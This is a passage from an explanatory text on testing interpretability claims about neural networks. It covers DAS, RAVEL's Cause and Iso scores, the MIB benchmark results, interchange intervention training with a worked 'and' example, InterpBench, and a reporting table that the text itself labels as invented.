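Before removing the subspace thought to hold a variable, researchers should calculate how far accuracy ought to fall if the network lost that variable. They should also remove random subspaces of the same size for comparison, and test the network on inputs that don't need the variable. If removing the original subspace lowers accuracy on those inputs too, it probably holds much more than the variable.

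### Variables that should stay the same

RAVEL measures this last problem directly. If a swap gives Paris the continent of Tokyo, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". It should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Huang and colleagues use two scores:

- Cause is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged.

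The final score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. Larger subspaces generally raise Cause and lower Iso. With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Multi-task DAS, which also trains for isolation, achieved the best results on Llama 2 7B with a subspace occupying 4 percent of the hidden state.

| Method | New entities | New templates |
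|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neurons chosen by a learned mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a swap with no effect would average about 50. The test uses facts that the model gets right, so such a swap would have an Iso of about 100 percent and a Cause near zero. Some of the methods scored below that average, and the best scored only 10 to 16 points above it. An average of 60 could also come from different pairs of scores, such as a Cause of 80 with an Iso of 40, or a Cause of 20 with an Iso of 100. Researchers should therefore report Cause and Iso separately.

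A low Iso doesn't always mean that a feature is false. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating a city's country from its language. If the model computes the language from the country, changing the country should change the language. Before running this check, researchers have to say which variables should stay the same under their algorithm, and they can test only the variables they think of.

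### Rival algorithms at equal size

The last check is to give each rival algorithm the same number of directions, training pairs and seeds. Otherwise, an algorithm may score higher because it had a larger subspace or a longer search. Some variables need more directions than others, so it is better to compare the algorithms at several subspace sizes.

A small difference in IIA between two algorithms may be due to chance. With 1,000 test pairs, an IIA of 90 percent has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between two such scores on separate samples has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A lead of 2 points is therefore weak evidence. Testing both algorithms on the same pairs and counting the pairs on which only one is right gives a more precise comparison. Even if one algorithm clearly wins, an untested one could fit the network better.

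### What the benchmark scores measure

The causal-variable track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests methods for finding variables on the same models and data. Researchers submit a map, its inverse and the coordinates they claim hold the variable, and the organisers score these on a private test set. Of the original methods, DAS did best overall, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

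The organisers opened the benchmark to outside teams in 2025. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that only one team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network to the training of the map, and the other adds only a simple nonlinear function. The table gives the IIA for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last column is for the better of the two extensions.

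| Variable | Whole hidden state | DAS | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |

The three city variables come from RAVEL, and half of their swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that does nothing would again score roughly 50 percent. The best DAS score for the country, 64 percent, could mean that the swap changed the country in 28 percent of the cases where it should have and never disturbed anything else. For the carry, three quarters of the swaps should change the answer, so doing nothing would score about 25 percent. The multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, so a 3-point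 gain on it is unconvincing.

The gains on the city variables are larger. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear maps might themselves learn the variables, and call for more controls. The simpler method did about as well as the one with the extra network, which is mildly reassuring, but neither result includes a comparison with an untrained model or a control task.

Mueller and colleagues hoped that more complex maps would find the carry, and wrote that beating their baselines would take genuine progress. The maps in *Parasite Features* cast doubt on this, because they could change Llama's sums as a carry would while using a feature that was probably false. A submission could therefore top the leaderboard the same way. The leaderboard shows which methods control the output best. To show which variables are real, a benchmark would also have to score control tasks, as CausalGym does.

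### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

We can't count a method's mistakes on ordinary networks because we don't know which algorithms they implement. One solution is to build networks whose algorithms are known.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) for this purpose and to improve how networks generalise. It uses the same swaps as DAS, but keeps the site fixed and changes the network's weights, θ:

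L(θ) = Σ loss(N(b, s), A(b, s))

N and A are again the outputs of the network and the algorithm after a swap. The swapped activations come from a run on the source, so the gradient reaches the weights before the site through both the base run and the source run. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network at that site.

A tiny network for "and" shows the effect of one update. Its inputs, a and b, are 1 for true and 0 for false:

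- first neuron = 0.45a + 0.05b
- second neuron = 0.05a + 0.5b
- output = true if the neurons add up to more than 1

The network gets all four inputs right. The proposed algorithm stores a in the first neuron and b in the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first neuron should give "true", since a is now 1 and b is still 1. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Its output differs from the algorithm's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, for an IIA of 81.25 percent.

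Geiger and colleagues trained on one such swap. The update raised 0.45 to 0.5012 and 0.5 to 0.5512, slightly increased the output weights and lowered the threshold to 0.9488. After the update, the same swap gives a weighted sum of about 1.08, so the network answers "true". All 32 swaps now succeed, and the network still gets every ordinary input right.

IIT was also applied to three larger tasks. In the first, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. The second required producing action sequences in a grid world, and the third used BERT on the artificial sentence pairs with quantifiers and negations. In all three, networks trained with IIT generalised better and matched the algorithm more closely under swaps than networks trained with additional examples or extra prediction tasks based on the same algorithm.

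Using these networks to evaluate swaps is somewhat circular, because their training rewards them for passing. Ordinary IIT also does little to constrain the rest of the network, which can still influence the answer by other routes.

### Compiled networks and InterpBench

*Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer without any training, so researchers know exactly what the network computes. Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, however, and according to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

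*InterpBench* (2024) combines the two approaches in a collection of 86 small transformers. Most of the algorithms come from compiled programs, but training determines the weights. Networks trained with ordinary IIT did not follow the programs correctly, so the benchmark uses a stricter version that also prevents components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

Success on InterpBench's models doesn't guarantee success on normally trained networks. Each of its models is very small and performs a single task, while a language model performs many at once with the same neurons. *InterpBench* therefore claims only that a method failing on its models won't work on advanced language models.

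A method's performance on a model with a known circuit may not predict its performance on an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit on sentences such as one in which John gives something to Mary, then measured how well several methods ranked the connections in that circuit. A perfect score was 1, and random guessing scored 0.44. The best method scored 0.81, but directly patching each connection scored only 0.28. On ordinary GPT-2, direct patching was the best method for finding circuits that behave like the full model. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests use different measures and direct patching was so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples.

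These tests also concern which components matter, not which variables they hold. For DAS, the most useful test networks would be ones known not to store a particular variable, like Network C, which adds three digits without first computing x + y. Researchers could then count how often DAS reports that variable anyway.

### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

If a network uses a variable, knowing about that variable should help predict the network's errors. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* tested this on five tasks, including price tagging, RAVEL and a multiple-choice exam. The researchers located variables on familiar inputs, then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign or using names from another language. These changes made the models less accurate.

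The more successful of their two methods, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new question and record its answer.
2. Copy the value of the key variable into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Measure how much probability the model now gives to the recorded answer, and average over the questions.

A high average means the answer depends on the variable rather than on the rest of the question, so the answer is more likely to be right. The other method, value probing, measures how clearly the subspace holds one value of the variable rather than another. A state close to the boundary between "above the lower price" and "below the lower price" suggests a mistake.

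The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, the new methods did about as well as the model's own confidence or slightly better. They did clearly better on changed inputs, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

Successfully predicting the model's mistakes on changed inputs is better evidence than another high IIA, because the search for the variables never trained on those inputs or mistakes. But predicting that an answer is wrong is easier than predicting which wrong answer the model will give. A subspace that holds the finished answer might also predict correctness well without showing how the model reached that answer. A stronger test would compare the proposed variable with a subspace from a control task. If both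 predicted mistakes equally well, the prediction would not support the proposed algorithm.

### Reporting a result

The table below shows how researchers might report one result. **The study and all its figures are invented.** The claim is that a language model adding three digits, x, y and a third, stores x + y in four directions at its last token in layer 14. Unless a row says otherwise, the figures are interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 2,000 new pairs for which the swap should change the answer, so a site with no effect scores zero.

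| Entry | Invented result | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of x + y | 91% | Near 0%: the site has no effect |
| Untrained network | 3% | Near 91%: the search creates the effect |
| Arbitrary words as answers | 9% | Near 91%: the score is not evidence for x + y |
| New wording | 88% | Near 0%: the subspace depends on the template |
| Larger sums than in training | 83% | Near 0%, with the model still right: the claim covers small sums only |
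| Range over five seeds | 87–92% | 20–91%: low scores for rivals mean little |
| Accuracy after removal (99% before) | 71%, or 99% with random directions removed | 99%: the model may not use the subspace |
| Model can still repeat z after the swap | 97% of cases | 30%: the subspace also affects z |
| Search for x alone inside the subspace | 12% | Near 100%: the site holds x and y separately |
| Best rival with four directions, on pairs where predictions differ | 14% | 90%: the test doesn't separate the algorithms |

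These figures support the conclusion that the model uses x + y at this site. It still gets 71 percent of sums right after the removal, so it probably also has another way to get the answer.

A score of 91 percent with arbitrary words would undermine the conclusion even if every other row stayed the same, because DAS could then make the model output almost anything. A high score for x alone would instead change the researchers' claim, because the model would still use both digits but would add them in a later layer.
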